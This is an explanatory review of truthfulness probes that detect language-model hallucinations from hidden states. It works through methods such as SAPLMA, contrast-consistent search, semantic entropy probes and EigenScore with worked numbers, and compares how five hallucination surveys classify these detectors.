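# How surveys of language-model hallucination treat truthfulness probes

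## What is a truthfulness probe, and how does it differ from checking a model's output?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false or that isn't supported by the document they were meant to rely on. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucination. A statement can have one fault without the other. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary which adds that the Nubian goat is a British domestic breed. This is true, but nothing in the summarized text supports it, so in a summary it counts as a hallucination.

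A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement or answer is false from the numbers a model computes internally while processing the statement or writing the answer. Most other detectors use the model's output, which can be the text, the probabilities of the words, or several answers to the same question. Surveys of hallucination research (papers that mainly classify and summarize other papers) list probes alongside output checks.

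### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text often three or four characters long. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one addition from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and another from a feed-forward network, which transforms the token's own vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next piece of text, and starts again.

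GPT-2, an early and small model, has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B, which is common in papers on probes, has 32 layers and, according to *VASAE* (2026), 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A twenty-token sentence therefore produces 640 hidden states in Llama, or about 2.6 million numbers, while a reader of the output sees only twenty tokens. Since the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, the hidden states hold at least as much information as the probabilities do, though this doesn't show how much of any extra information helps to find errors.

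To build a probe, a researcher first collects statements or answers whose truth is known, runs them through the model and stores the hidden states. The truth labels can come from people or from another model. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark the smallest stretches of text in each response that would have to change. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a model with web search to label names, dates and citations, and a human checker agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. The researcher also has to choose which hidden states to keep. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe after each attention step and each feed-forward step, while Obeso and colleagues used a single layer 95% of the way through the model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried both the last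 token of the answer and the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The second step is to fit a classifier to the stored vectors. The simplest and most common choice is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the bias, a single number. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. False statements are labelled 1, so p is the estimated probability that the statement is false. Fitting means adjusting w and b to keep a penalty low across the training set. The usual penalty is −log p for a false statement and −log(1 − p) for a true one, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe consists of 4,097 numbers, and fitting it doesn't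 change the language model.

In the third step, the probe scores new statements. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and fitting had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If a new statement gives the hidden state (1.5, 0.5), then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so the probe rates the statement as probably false. Another statement gives (0.2, 1.4), so w·h + b = 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5. The sigmoid of −1.5 is about 0.18, so the probe rates this statement as probably true. The probe is measuring how far each hidden state lies along the direction of w. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

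A probe that computes a weighted sum can separate true statements from false ones only if a flat boundary runs between the model's internal representations of them. Nobody designs language models to have such a boundary, yet probing studies keep finding one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call the mechanism unclear but suggest one way the boundary could arise. In a toy model trained on data where true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, distinguishing true statements from false ones helps to predict the text that follows, and a linear separation emerges.

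Papers on detection mostly report quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random false item above a random true one. Suppose a probe gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible false-true pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Flagging answers in practice still requires a cut-off. Here, a cut-off of 0.5 catches two of the three false answers and wrongly flags one true one.

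### Checking the output instead

Output-level methods fall into a few families, and each has a blind spot of its own.

Fact-checking compares the output with an outside source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The checker looks up the central bank's latest figure, finds 5.00% and flags the error. Longer answers take more work because the checker must first split them into separate claims. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and further calls to a language model. Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks measure hallucination, that the rules for what counts as a claim also determine the denominator of the final score. Fact-checking can catch an error that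 the model repeats with full confidence, but it helps less with faulty reasoning, where there may be nothing to look up.

A signal that takes less computation is the probability the model gave to its own words. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Multiplying gives long answers low scores just because they are long, so most methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead (here about −0.34). Low values suggest that the model was unsure, but it may have been unsure only about the wording. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them.

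Agreement among repeated samples gets round this. The detector puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers match. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to find what they call confabulations: answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that another random draw would have produced something else. Their method groups the sampled answers by meaning and then computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. In the simplest variant, the probability of group k is its share of the samples, p_k, and the semantic entropy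 is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose a model is asked five times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H is about 0.95 using natural logarithms. H would be 0 if all five answers meant Canberra, and log 5, or about 1.61, if they named five different cities. An entropy over the exact strings would also be 1.61 for the original five answers, because each is worded differently.

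Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, against 0.691 for the version that ignores meaning. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, used five samples and newer models, and semantic entropy reached only about 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' own examples, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups and treated a consistent answer as an uncertain one. A more fundamental limit is that semantic entropy can't detect a common misconception that the model repeats every time, because five samples that all name Sydney also have an entropy of 0.

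The last family of methods asks the model directly. One method asks it to state a confidence figure in words. Another, known as P(True), shows the model a statement, asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and compares the probabilities of the two letters. Under the formula in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B give a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Stated confidence tends to be the weaker of the two methods. On the smallest model in their benchmark, Li and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while methods that compare repeated samples by wording or by entailment scored between 0.68 and 0.69.

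### Access and cost

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box detector needs only the text that the model returns. A grey-box detector also needs the token probabilities, and a white-box detector needs the model's internal computation, including its hidden states. Belikova and Rykov use only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box, so the same method can have different labels in different papers. Semantic entropy fits more than one category under either scheme, because its full form uses token probabilities while the variant in the example above needs only text.

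Probes are white-box methods, so most people who use a commercial model can't use them. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, raise this objection to both white-box and grey-box detectors, since many companies offer their models only through a restricted interface. A partial workaround is to feed the text to a second, open model and probe that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues report that probes trained on one model can detect hallucinations in the output of others. Belikova and Rykov warn that this workaround replaces the original model's signal with the second model's, and say papers should report it separately from direct access.

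For those who do have access, the appeal of a probe lies in its cost. It reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, needs no outside source, and can score each token as it appears, so that a system could flag an invented citation before the answer is finished. Sampling multiplies the work by five to ten, by Kossen and colleagues' estimate. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on a model with three billion parameters, averaging over four datasets:

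| Detector | Access | Extra generations per answer | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | grey-box | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hidden-state probe | white-box | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | black-box | 1 | 10.9 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | grey-box | 1 | 173.9 |
| Semantic entropy | grey-box | 5 | 443.8 |

The absolute times depend on the hardware, but the gap between one pass and six is too wide for that to matter much. As the top two rows show, token probability takes the same time as a probe. It also needs less access to the model and no labelled training data, so reading hidden states is justified only if the probe is more accurate.

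### What readers take from a survey

Few people who need a detector will read the original papers on all of these methods, and a survey saves them from having to. Researchers also use surveys in their own papers. CH-Wang and colleagues took their definitions of hallucination from one. Li and colleagues cite two in support of their division into black-box, grey-box and white-box methods. Kossen and colleagues refer readers to surveys for the wider field and review only the work closest to their own. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a 2025 survey, gives newcomers a typical overview. It divides detectors into white-box and black-box and describes the approaches in each group. A reader who picks a method from such an overview will know about its weaknesses only if the survey mentions them.

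The most serious omissions in a survey's treatment of truthfulness probes would be their failures to transfer to new kinds of data and the question of what they measure. Probes learn from labelled examples and may fail on material unlike those examples; CH-Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that theirs "generalize poorly from one task to another". A survey that reports only scores on the kind of data the probes were trained on leaves out such failures. A classifier that separates true from false statements may also have picked up truth, the model's uncertainty, or some feature of the wording that happened to go with the labels, and its AUROC could be the same in each case. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, make the general point that high predictive performance does not by itself establish the role of an internal representation.

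## Which probing methods does a survey have to cover, and how does each work?

Truthfulness probes use similar classifiers, either a weighted sum or a small neural network. The methods differ mainly in where their training labels come from, which matters because a probe learns to predict whatever its labels record. Some researchers write true and false statements, some use no truth labels, and others grade the model's own answers.

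Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024, and their inventors tested them on models that are now several generations old, so the original scores are out of date. Li and colleagues retested eight hidden-state methods for their OpenHalDet benchmark, using four newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their averages for question answering appear below beside the original scores.

### Labelled statements

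SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) is a classifier for single sentences that later papers often use as a baseline. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it on 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and well-known scientific facts. For most topics, they filled in sentences from tables. For example, they used hydrogen's row to write the true statement that its atomic number is 1, and a value from another row, picked at random, to write the false statement that it is 34. They ran each sentence through a language model, stored the hidden state at the final word and fitted a neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. With 4,096 inputs, this network has about 1.1 million parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097.

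The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, to keep it from learning a topic's facts. Its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model from Meta, and 83% on Llama-2-7b. Guessing would give about 50%, and prompting OPT with a few labelled examples and asking whether a statement was true gave only about 54%. The probe figures are for whichever of five layers did best on the test sentences, the 20th of 32 in OPT and the 16th in Llama. At the last layer, accuracy was 64% for OPT and 71% for Llama.

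Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on 245 sentences generated by OPT, which are closer to what a hallucination detector would have to classify. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The probe rated roughly 70% of these sentences true, while human judges rated just under half true. When 30% of the sentences were set aside to choose a new threshold, the best layer's accuracy rose to 71%. In the OpenHalDet retest, Li and colleagues retrained SAPLMA on graded answers from each dataset, and its AUROC on question answering was between 0.74 and 0.81.

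SAPLMA's network can use any pattern that helps it match the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups SAPLMA with logistic regression as "statistics-based" probes, and contrasts them with "geometry-oriented" probes, which are designed to find a direction assumed to correspond to truth.

The best-known geometric method is the mass-mean probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compute it without any fitting. They average the hidden states of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false statements (μ⁻), and take the difference:

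θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here x is a hidden state minus the mean hidden state of the whole dataset. True statements are labeled 1, the reverse of the earlier convention, so a high p means the statement is probably true.

Marks and Tegmark don't rely on logistic regression because it may find a direction that classifies well but isn't the direction in which truth varies. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), so that θ = (2, 2). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4 for an unrelated reason, such as how famous the city in the statement is, while the second has a variance of only 0.25. A classifier is more accurate if it gives the noisier number less weight. Dividing each entry of θ by the matching variance gives (0.5, 8), which almost ignores the first number even though truth changes both numbers equally. In general, the correction is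 to multiply θ by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when the data are normally distributed. They use the correction only when the test statements come from the training dataset. For other datasets, where the unrelated variation may be different, they use θ without the correction.

Marks and Tegmark used simple template statements saying that a city is in a country, a Spanish word has an English meaning, or one number is larger than another. Some datasets add "not" or join two statements. They took the hidden state at the closing punctuation mark because they had found that swapping hidden states there changed the model's own true-or-false verdicts. On the two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the mass-mean probe was about as accurate as logistic regression, and probes trained only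 on number comparisons scored above 95% on the Spanish-word statements. They chose easy statements whose facts the model was very likely to have learned. They say they can't separate truth from related properties such as being widely believed.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to find where to shift a model's internal activity as it wrote, with the aim of making it more truthful. Attention in each layer is split into several units called heads, each of which produces a short vector. They trained one linear probe for every head in LLaMA-7B. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Pairing each question with its listed true and false answers gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They trained each probe on four fifths of these pairs, using its head's vector at the last token of the answer as input.

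Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the remaining pairs correctly. This figure somewhat overstates the probe's success. It is the best result from 1,024 classifiers on the data used to compare them, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *INSIDE*. TruthfulQA also lists more false answers than true ones, 4.1 against 3.2 per question, so calling every answer false would score about 56%. Li, Patel and colleagues stress a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers, which they take as a sign that the model contains information it doesn't use. But the probe has an easier task, since it only has to judge an answer that someone else supplied.

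### Training without truth labels

Labels are costly, and people can't supply them for questions they are unable to answer. Contrast-consistent search replaces them with a logical requirement, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-or-no questions and write two versions of each. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". They run both through the model and keep the two hidden states. Since the most obvious difference between the two is the final word, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability of being true, and training minimizes

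loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes hedging. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" for the question about cats. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the second is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. Giving 0.5 to both would make the first term 0 but the second 0.25. Giving 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the loss to 0.0025. To answer the question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

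Swapping the probabilities, so that "Yes" gets 0.05 and "No" gets 0.95, also gives a loss of 0.0025, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high probe output means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on each test set and kept the higher accuracy, which requires test labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

The researchers tested the probe on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers, after balancing their bias towards one label, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy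 did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

Contrast-consistent search is better suited to research than to practical use. Azaria and Mitchell don't use it because it requires rewriting a statement as a question, running the model twice and training on the same topic as the test. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) gives a proof that the method's loss doesn't single out knowledge. When Li and colleagues retested the method, its AUROC on question answering was between 0.54 and 0.62, not far above guessing.

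EigenScore, the method in *INSIDE*, has no classifier and so isn't strictly a probe, but surveys of hidden-state methods still need to cover it. It does the same job as semantic entropy without grouping the answers by meaning. Chen and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, take the hidden state at the last token of each from the middle layer, and measure how far the ten vectors spread out:

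E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

K is the number of answers, and Σ is a K-by-K matrix that records how each answer's vector varies with every other's. I is the identity matrix, and α is 0.001, which keeps the determinant above zero. If two answers have identical vectors, Σ could be a matrix with 1 in all four entries. Its eigenvalues are then 2 and 0, and E is half the sum of log 2.001 and log 0.001, or about −3.1. If the two vectors are unrelated, the off-diagonal entries are 0, both eigenvalues are 1, and E is about 0. A higher E means more disagreement between the answers, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination.

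On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, while comparing the wording of the answers gave 0.75. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, it was slightly behind plain token probability (0.827 against 0.836). Chen and colleagues also cut off extreme values in the hidden states to try to catch errors that the model repeats with confidence, but this added only about one point. In the OpenHalDet retest, which used five samples, EigenScore fell to between 0.59 and 0.64. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) classes EigenScore as a hybrid of internal-state and consistency methods. It also describes a related method, LLM-Check, which avoids sampling by computing a similar score from the tokens of a single answer.

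MIND uses labels produced by a program. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, cut Wikipedia articles off just before a randomly chosen name and let the model finish the sentence. If the continuation starts with the right name, it counts as correct. If the name doesn't appear, it counts as a hallucination. A small neural network learns to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. In a preliminary test with 5,000 training and 5,000 test samples from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy was 71%. Su and colleagues report that MIND beat earlier detectors on human-checked sentences from six models.

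The labelling rule is easy to apply but crude. Suppose an article on Marie Curie breaks off before the word "Warsaw" and the model continues with "Poland". MIND's rule marks the sentence as a hallucination even though it is true. Li and colleagues retested MIND on question answering and found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. They had trained it on graded answers, so this result supports the classifier but doesn't test the automatic labels.

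HaloScope estimates labels from a model's hidden states. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method finds a subspace (a limited set of directions) among the hidden states, uses an answer's position there to estimate whether the answer is hallucinated, and trains a truthfulness classifier on these estimates. The method assumes that hallucinated and correct answers separate along those directions. Its retest scores, between 0.57 and 0.61, suggest that the answers often don't separate this way on these models.

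### Labels from the model's own answers

A detector in use has to judge text that the model has just written, so the most direct training data is other text written by the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave four models questions from ten datasets, without restricting the length of the answers. They labelled each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, left out refusals, and trained linear probes on the hidden states.

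Their main contribution concerns which token the probe should use. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply that it is Hartford and go on to describe the city. Earlier probes usually took the last token of the reply, but by then the model may be several clauses past the answer. Orgad and colleagues used the "exact answer" tokens instead, the ones whose replacement would make the answer right or wrong, in this case "Hartford". These are some of their AUROCs:

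| Token the probe uses | Mistral-7b, TriviaQA | Mistral-7b, mathematics | Llama-3-8b, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8b, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The gain is large in three of the four columns and small in the other. This makes older comparisons hard to interpret, since a probe's weak result may be due to the choice of token. The better token has to be located first. Orgad and colleagues did this with a language model given a few worked examples, which takes extra computation.

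The first row of the table covers probes that use only the question. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the question is the same whatever answer follows. If the model would say "Hartford" on one try and "New Haven" on the next, such a probe must give both the same score. It can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong, but a system could use that estimate to look something up or decline to answer before it starts writing. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested the idea on 15 kinds of text-generation task and report an average accuracy of 84.32%. They also found that hidden states indicate whether the query was in the model's training data, which could be part of the explanation. Their accuracy figure isn't comparable with the AUROCs above, because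 always predicting a hallucination would be 80% accurate on a task where the model hallucinated on 80% of queries.

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learn from the model's own answers, but without labels for whether those answers are correct. The researcher samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains a linear probe to predict it from the hidden states of a single pass. The compute-heavy sampling happens only during training. The probe inherits a weakness of semantic entropy, because misconceptions that the model repeats every time enter the training data as safe answers. Later papers tested how well these probes predict whether answers are correct, with mixed results. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.78 for them over three models and four datasets,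 and the OpenHalDet averages for question answering range from 0.65 to 0.81.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on human judgements of whether a source text supports each part of a response. The model, Llama-2-13b, summarized news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and wrote restaurant descriptions from lists of attributes. One probe is linear and handles one token at a time, another takes a weighted average over all the response's tokens so far, and a third combines several probes. In two of the three tasks, the best probe's F1 score for whole responses was above 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. The probes came within 5% of peak performance as early as layer 4, much earlier than the middle layers where SAPLMA did best, so the two methods may use different information.

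### Newer designs

Most of the probes so far take a hidden state from one layer. The ICR Probe uses the changes between layers instead. ICR stands for Information Contribution to Residual Stream, where the residual stream is the vector that the layers keep adding to. Each layer's update comes partly from attention and partly from the feed-forward network, which, on the usual account, adds facts stored in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which of the two drives each update, and compute a score in three steps:

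1. For a given token and layer, average the attention scores over all heads. This shows which other tokens the layer draws on.
2. Take the change in the token's hidden state at that layer and measure how far it points towards the hidden state of each token in the context.
3. Compare the two patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is 0 when they are identical.

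The score is low when the update follows attention and rises as the feed-forward network has more influence. Averaging over tokens leaves one number per layer, so an answer from a 32-layer model becomes 32 numbers instead of 4,096. The classifier is a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters, compared with about a million for SAPLMA.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ICR Probe on three models and four datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, with scores from 0.73 to 0.84, and SAPLMA had the highest in the other two. In a retest by Li and colleagues, the ICR Probe averaged between 0.58 and 0.61 on question answering, well below SAPLMA's 0.74 to 0.81. The two studies used different models, and the retest alone doesn't establish which ranking is right. Still, a survey that repeats only Zhang and colleagues' 2025 results would give readers a ranking that a later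 study failed to reproduce.

Prompt embedding probes change the model's input. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few vectors that don't correspond to any words to the vectors for the question and answer, usually at the beginning. Training adjusts these added vectors together with the weights of an ordinary linear probe, while the language model stays fixed, so that the vectors bring out whatever helps the probe. Ten such vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus the linear probe, have about 45,000 adjustable numbers in total. PRISM, another recent method, also changes the input, using a prompt, and aims for better transfer.

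Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Their method beat a linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model size and subject. On trivia with the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both probes were close to chance (0.519 and 0.514). A version that processes the question before the model has written anything also beat the linear probe that had access to the answer in eight of nine cases. However, neither probe did much better than chance on a dataset left out of training.

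The improvement requires more computation. Fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states is quick, but adjusting the inserted vectors means running the whole language model repeatedly, which took about 85 minutes on one graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and about 27 hours for the largest model on mathematics. The inserted vectors also change every hidden state after them, so the detector can't reuse the hidden states computed while the model wrote the answer and has to process the text a second time.

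### What each method predicts

All of these methods appear in the literature as hallucination detectors, but their definitions of error differ. Orgad and colleagues count any mistake, including a wrong sum. Azaria and Mitchell say they detect false statements, not hallucination in the sense of departing from a source. Marks and Tegmark consider only declarative sentences, so they don't treat a question followed by the answer "France" as either true or false.

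| What the detector predicts | Methods | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a supplied statement | SAPLMA, mass-mean probe, contrast-consistent search | The statement is factually wrong, or gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question |
| Truth of a supplied answer | Inference-time intervention probes | The answer is among TruthfulQA's false ones |
| Recall of a name | MIND | The continuation leaves out the name in the Wikipedia article |
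| Correctness of the model's own answer | Exact-answer probes, ICR Probe, prompt embedding probes, HaloScope (with estimated labels) | The answer doesn't match the reference |
| Risk of error before answering | Probes on the question alone | The model goes on to answer wrongly |
| Uncertainty | EigenScore, semantic entropy probes | Repeated answers differ in meaning |
| Support in a source | CH-Wang and colleagues' probes | The source doesn't back up the text |

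These targets can conflict over a single sentence. Suppose a model summarizes a travel article that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and every summary it writes repeats the claim. A probe for factual truth should flag the claim, but a probe for uncertainty should pass it because the summaries all agree, and a probe for support in the source should pass it because it appears in the article. CH-Wang and colleagues created the opposite conflict in some of their training examples by editing the source and leaving the response unchanged. A response calling Elvis Presley one of the most famous musicians of the twentieth century remained true, but it became a hallucination once the source described him as one of the least known.

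Benchmarks usually hide these differences because they need a single label. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini marks each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and Li and colleagues score every detector on the first two categories. A semantic entropy probe could therefore predict uncertainty perfectly and still score badly on OpenHalDet if the model it monitors is often wrong without being uncertain.

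## Where do hallucination surveys place probes among detection methods?

Five surveys from 2024 to 2026 each categorize detection methods differently, and none has a category for trained probes. Surveys that cover probes tend to group them with methods that work differently or place them in several categories. This matters because a reader choosing a detector from a survey will mostly compare it with others in the same category.

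### How the surveys divide up detection

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors first by the kind of error they look for. Some look for conflicts with real-world facts, and others for text that departs from a source document or from the user's instructions. The survey then divides factual detectors into fact-checking and uncertainty estimation. Sorting by error suits methods that check a model's output, since a fact-checker needs an encyclopedia while a checker of summaries needs the summarized article. It suits probes less well, because it separates probes that use similar methods. SAPLMA looks for false statements and CH-Wang and colleagues' probes look for departures from a source, but both fit a small classifier to hidden states.

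*Loki's Dance of Illusions* groups detectors by how much access to the model they need. Its white-box group contains every method that needs more than the model's text, and its black-box group contains methods that compare answers, ask the model for its confidence, or use a second model. This is the most practical of the five schemes for someone choosing a detector, because it first shows which methods they can run.

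*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), later revised to include work from 2026, sorts detection methods into five categories. Retrieval methods compare the output with outside sources, uncertainty methods look for low confidence, embedding methods compare meanings as vectors, learning methods train a classifier to recognize hallucinations, and self-consistency methods compare several answers. These categories overlap because they classify methods by different properties. "Retrieval" refers to a detector's source of evidence, "uncertainty" to the quantity it measures, and "learning" to how it was built. A classifier that learns to estimate uncertainty from hidden states therefore belongs in at least two of them. The survey's summary table assigns many methods to more than one category, but its text discusses each method under a single heading.

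*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), the most recent of the five, sorts causes, detectors and remedies by whether they relate to the training data, the training process or inference, the stage at which the finished model answers questions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) devotes its detection chapter to benchmarks and metrics. The chapter has headings for TruthfulQA, measures of faithfulness and human evaluation, but none for hidden states. Most of the tools it covers are for measuring how often a model hallucinates, not for flagging a particular answer.

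According to Alansari and Luqman's comparison of earlier surveys, neither *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2023) nor Qi and colleagues' 2024 survey of automatic hallucination evaluation proposes a new taxonomy of detection methods, though Qi and colleagues do cover benchmarks and metrics.

Such comparison tables are a poor guide to which surveys cover detection. The tables in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* and in Lamba and colleagues' survey share four earlier surveys. The first table lists three of them, including *Siren's Song*, as covering detection, while the second lists none. Alansari and Luqman credit *Cognitive Mirage*, another 2023 survey, with a new detection taxonomy, but Lamba and colleagues mark it as having nothing on detection. Stricter criteria may explain part of the disagreement, since Lamba and colleagues require detection at a particular stage of a model's life. But their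 own survey is the only one in their table with any tick for detection.

### What "internal states" refers to

Huang and colleagues' survey has a heading called "LLM internal states" within uncertainty estimation, but the three methods under it all concern the probabilities of words. A reader who knows the literature would expect to find hidden-state methods there, because several of the best-known papers on them use the phrase "internal state" or "internal states" in their titles. Examples are Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* and Ji and colleagues' *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*.

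One method takes the lowest token probability within each key concept of an answer. If a name in the answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is about 0.72, which looks fairly safe, but the minimum of 0.3 exposes the low-probability token. Another method has the model explain a concept and then recover the concept's name from the explanation. It uses the probability of the recovered name to score the model's familiarity with the concept. A third method sets a threshold on the entropy of the answer's first token, because this entropy was higher after prompts designed to induce hallucinations than after ordinary prompts.

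None of these methods requires access to hidden states. The lowest-probability and first-token methods are grey-box because they need only token probabilities. Huang and colleagues contrast "internal states" with "LLM behavior", their heading for methods that work when a company's interface returns only text. They therefore separate text from probabilities and count probabilities as internal. There is some reason to do this, since the model computes probabilities from its last hidden state and many interfaces don't return them. But it leaves the survey's scheme without a name for the information in earlier layers.

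Two other headings in the same chapter could be mistaken for references to probes. "Internal checking" is fact-checking that uses the model itself as the reference source. In one method, the model writes questions about its draft and then answers them. Another method, P(True), involves asking the model whether a statement is correct. "Classifier-based metrics" are closer to probes because they use trained classifiers, but these classifiers read a source text and an output and judge whether the source supports the output. Huang and colleagues also use the word "probing" differently, to mean questioning a model through prompts.

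SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search both predate 2024, so timing doesn't explain why the part of the chapter on factual errors omits them. The survey does mention that a model's activations contain something like a belief about truth, but in the chapter on causes, in a passage on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

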